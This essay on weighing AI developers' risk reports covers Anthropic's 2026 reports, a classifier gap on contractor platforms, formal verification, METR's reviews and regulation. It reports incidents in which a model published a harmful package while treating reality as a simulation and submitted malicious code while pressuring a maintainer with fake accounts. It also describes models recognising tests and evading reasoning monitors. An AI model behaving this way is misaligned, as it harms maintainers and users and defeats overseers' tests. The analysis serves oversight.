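> Pr(argument fails) ≤ Pr(first premise false) + … + Pr(last premise false)

If an argument rests on five premises that each have a 2% chance of being false, it has up to a 10% chance of failing. A failure would remove the reader's reason for believing the rating, though it wouldn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe.

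### A misuse argument, premise by premise

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, assessed four kinds of catastrophic risk. One was that a person or small group with limited resources might use Claude to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates this risk "very low but not negligible". The main safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. A reader can reconstruct the argument from the report's summary:

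| Premise | Status | Support in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Models with lighter protection know too little to help much | Partly tested | Evaluations found them weaker, but "too little" is a judgement |
| Classifiers block dangerous requests to the stronger models | Tested | Attack exercises and bounties for outsiders who find a way through |
| Anthropic fixes widely usable ways around the classifiers before they do harm | Partly tested | Searches for known ones |
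| People exempt from the classifiers are trustworthy | Assumed | Manual vetting |
| Nobody steals the models | Assumed | Security controls |
| All other traffic passes through the classifiers | Assumed, and not stated | None |

Anthropic also redacted one whole appendix, including its title, so an outsider can't tell which premise it supports, if any.

The last premise was false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what Anthropic disclosed in its next risk report in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a warning.

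An earlier safeguards plan from Anthropic also exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions. These users were contractors whom outside vendors had screened, and many of the vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic now believes that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. The share of traffic that bypassed the classifiers is a poor measure of the coverage gap, because an attacker who knew about the gap could have applied for such a job.

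Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message that people sent on those platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms but not misses. Suppose staff read 10,000 random exchanges that the model had not flagged and found no harmful ones. By the formula for error-free trials, the 95% upper limit would still be about 40,000 harmful exchanges among 133 million. A regulator should ask what share of the known attack exercises the model flagged, which would be a much easier way to test its ability to find misuse.

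Anthropic changed its February rating from very low to low and admitted that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now thinks other such gaps are more likely. Few companies publish corrections like this one, which is good evidence of candour. The correction also shows why a regulator should ask for a list of every route to a model before reading any test of its filters.

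Anthropic continued to test its biology classifiers through bounties from April to September 2026, comparing the bounty hunters with an automated attacker on eight questions and three generations of classifiers. When a classifier on the newer Fable 5 model detects a dangerous biology request, Anthropic passes the request to a model that is less capable in biology, and accepts that some legitimate users will get worse answers. This work strengthens the second premise but not the last one.

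Records of real misuse help a little. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. These are cases Anthropic caught, so they can't show how many it missed.

The August report also changed P for the related risk of new kinds of biological weapon. The Next Web explains that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic may have good reasons for the new definition, and it disclosed the change, unlike JPMorgan when it changed its VaR model. But a reader who compares only the ratings would miss it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that companies should need much stronger reasons to loosen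 a rule when they are about to break it.

### A proof about a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to replace arguments like this one with proofs. Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification. In a simplified form, the guarantee is:

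> For every world w that the model allows, Pr(the AI breaks the specification in w) ≤ ε

The world model is the uncertainty set, U, because it determines which worlds the proof covers. The specification is P, and the proof is the certificate. The proof of safe advice for drones is a small example. Its world model had two aircraft at constant speeds, its specification was a minimum distance between them, and its verifier was a backwards search.

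Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that nobody can build an accurate enough model of the settings that matter most. For a system that answers biology questions, the world model would have to predict what people do with the answers and how pathogens behave in human bodies. Testing can reveal errors in such a model but can't show that it is complete. For example, a proof that assumed every request passed through a classifier could have been flawless and still covered none of the 133 million exchanges on the contractor platforms.

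Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that a world model needn't be complete, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on what the AI can do. It can also be designed conservatively, to predict wide ranges instead of exact values. Monitors can compare its predictions with events and switch to a safer system when the two don't match.

The reply is convincing for an AI that can only adjust the flow of power in an electricity grid, but weaker for a chatbot. If the model allows every human reaction to an answer, the verifier can approve hardly any answers. If it allows only some reactions, someone has to justify leaving out the rest. Also, a monitor helps only if there is time to react, and the harm from a dangerous answer may appear months later.

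Progress since 2024 has mostly been in the verifier. Software can now check in seconds the collision-avoidance properties that took hours or days in 2017, and AI systems can write long proofs that a computer checks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme on the idea, led by Dalrymple, with applications such as energy networks. No one has yet produced a validated world model for a general-purpose assistant, and faster proofs don't help to build one.

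### When a model recognises the test

Most evidence in risk reports comes from tests, so the argument assumes that a model behaves in use as it does when tested. A model that can recognise a test may break this assumption:

> measured failure rate = Pr(recognised) × failure rate if recognised + Pr(not recognised) × failure rate if not

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 98% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The successor appears five times as safe, although both models misbehave 5% of the time in real use.

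A model can also make the opposite error and mistake real conditions for a test. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, quotes Anthropic's account of such a case. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model was operating in a real environment. It recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, but "nonetheless convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". By Anthropic's account, the earliest incident under discussion happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months.

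In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, the same model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and cyber safeguards off, and it reports no harm. Its analysis, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), reports that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful.

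This is evidence against the comforting explanation that the model attacked only because it thought nobody was at risk, but doesn't rule it out, because the model may not have believed what it was told. The same evidence shows that a model's answers about right and wrong are a weak guide to what it will do, so a regulator shouldn't accept a questionnaire in place of a test of behaviour.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they more often said that they were being tested. They may be safer, better at recognising tests, or both, and the attack rate alone can't show which. The same problem arises with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reports fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than with the previous model. The system card, a document of test results released with a new model, also reports more signs that the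 model detected that it was being evaluated, as Mowshowitz noted in a review. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Developers could report failure rates separately for runs in which the model mentions a test and runs in which it doesn't. A gap between the two rates would be a clear warning, but the lack of one would be less informative, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

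Anthropic acknowledged the problem in August. It divides its argument about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, into eight numbered claims with supporting claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being evaluated "may be more prevalent than we believe". Mowshowitz argues that this awareness could undermine alignment tests more than Anthropic allows, and would do so most in a dangerous model. Anthropic also accepts that if its first claim is wrong and its models have strong hidden abilities, many of the other claims fail too. Checking the claims one at a time would therefore understate the risk, as it would with bank models that share an assumption.

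### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has provided the most detailed outside challenge to these reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research. METR criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey that formed part of the evidence, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It judged the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence had since appeared. METR's second review took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make in response.

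The terms of the later reviews varied a good deal:

| Subject in 2026 | METR's evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview, and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August report, October | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact it |
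| Pace of AI research, November | Eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff | Could redact non-public information |

The September terms come from METR (2026). For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A right of veto still matters when nobody uses it, because readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic blocked.

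The November review was much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. The staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

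The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, mostly because AI helps researchers work faster. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year ago, but omitted the condition about well-specified tasks.

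METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differ. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

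The difference matters because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

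The choice of baseline could change the answer. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year on average before October 2025, but by 13 in the fastest sustained period. A current rate of 19 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.5 times the fastest rate. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. That may well be right, but outsiders can't tell from the published figures.

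They can't do so partly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment quotes Anthropic's reason as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and a reader can't tell how much of the redacted text each reason would justify.

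Just before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after the assessment, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The timing suggests that METR's work had some influence, but Anthropic was already close to announcing that it had met the threshold.

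US bank supervisors judge critical review by the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. METR's incentives were fairly good. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it used free computing credits, and it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The larger problem is that METR depends on access to companies for its evaluations, and it noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

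METR's competence is harder to question. It found an error in Anthropic's survey and a misleading phrase in the company's report. It also reached a conclusion that its staff had not expected, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. However, METR did not ask to test the unreleased models, and models score close to the maximum on the most useful benchmarks.

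METR had little formal influence. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR could reach a conclusion, and METR could not insist on it. JPMorgan's reviewers could have refused to approve a model, whereas METR can only publish, and only what remains after redaction. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an internal governance body, can demand an outside review of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not done so. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the evidence instead.

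Anthropic also asked Claude to review part of its August report. Claude had access to internal documents and messages, and the review took 24 minutes. It criticised Anthropic for fully redacting an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about alignment. Such a review is a quick way to find omissions. But Claude belonged to the family of models under review, as it pointed out, and Anthropic published the report without fixing the problems.

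### OpenAI's dismissals

Outside reviewers depend on staff who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust", saying an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

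Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside the company. Either way, a researcher who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, and who doesn't know exactly which rule they broke, has a good reason to tell evaluators less, which could weaken outside review. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing what staff may share with an evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases.

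METR had also worked inside OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affect its production systems, but METR has not verified this. At JPMorgan, the reviewers attached a condition to their approval and never checked whether anyone had met it.

### Powers in law and in proposals

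California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law does not require outside review, but developers must say how they use outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

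The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a risk report on each of the most capable models, normally without redactions, and bring in independent evaluators unless an exception applies. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act behind the code is binding.

| Question | California's SB 53 | EU code and AI Act | Amodei's November proposals |
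|---|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test the model? | No | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | Yes, with evaluators inside the companies |
| Can an authority stop it? | The law gives no such power | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market | The government could block risky training |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None specified in the outline |

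SB 53's rules for large developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue. The law also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable ones made in good faith. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be exempt, since its central estimate was below 2. SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients.

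The EU has much stronger powers, and its AI Office gets technical assistance from METR. But the duties the EU places on companies generally begin when they put a model on the market. In August Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it had no plans to release. California's rule on internal use suits such a model better, although the state receives only a summary.

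Amodei's plan addresses this gap because it applies during training and before a model helps to build its successor. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one. METR's fieldwork at Anthropic took 78 days, so a 60-day wait would have ended before the evaluators finished, and a 90-day wait would have left a regulator 12 days to act. The number of days should therefore be a minimum, and the wait should continue until a review is complete and someone has responded to it.

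Critics attack the plan from both sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge deserves an answer because evaluators and mandatory assessments cost a small company proportionately more. One answer might be to exempt developers far behind the leaders. Safety advocates had complained in October that a bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress was too weak. The Next Web reported that the bill required no licence for evaluators and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. The government would have to meet that very high standard using evidence that the developer holds and can redact.

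Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's voluntary six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, while smaller-scale research continued. A legal waiting period that restricted only the largest training runs could have the same weakness.
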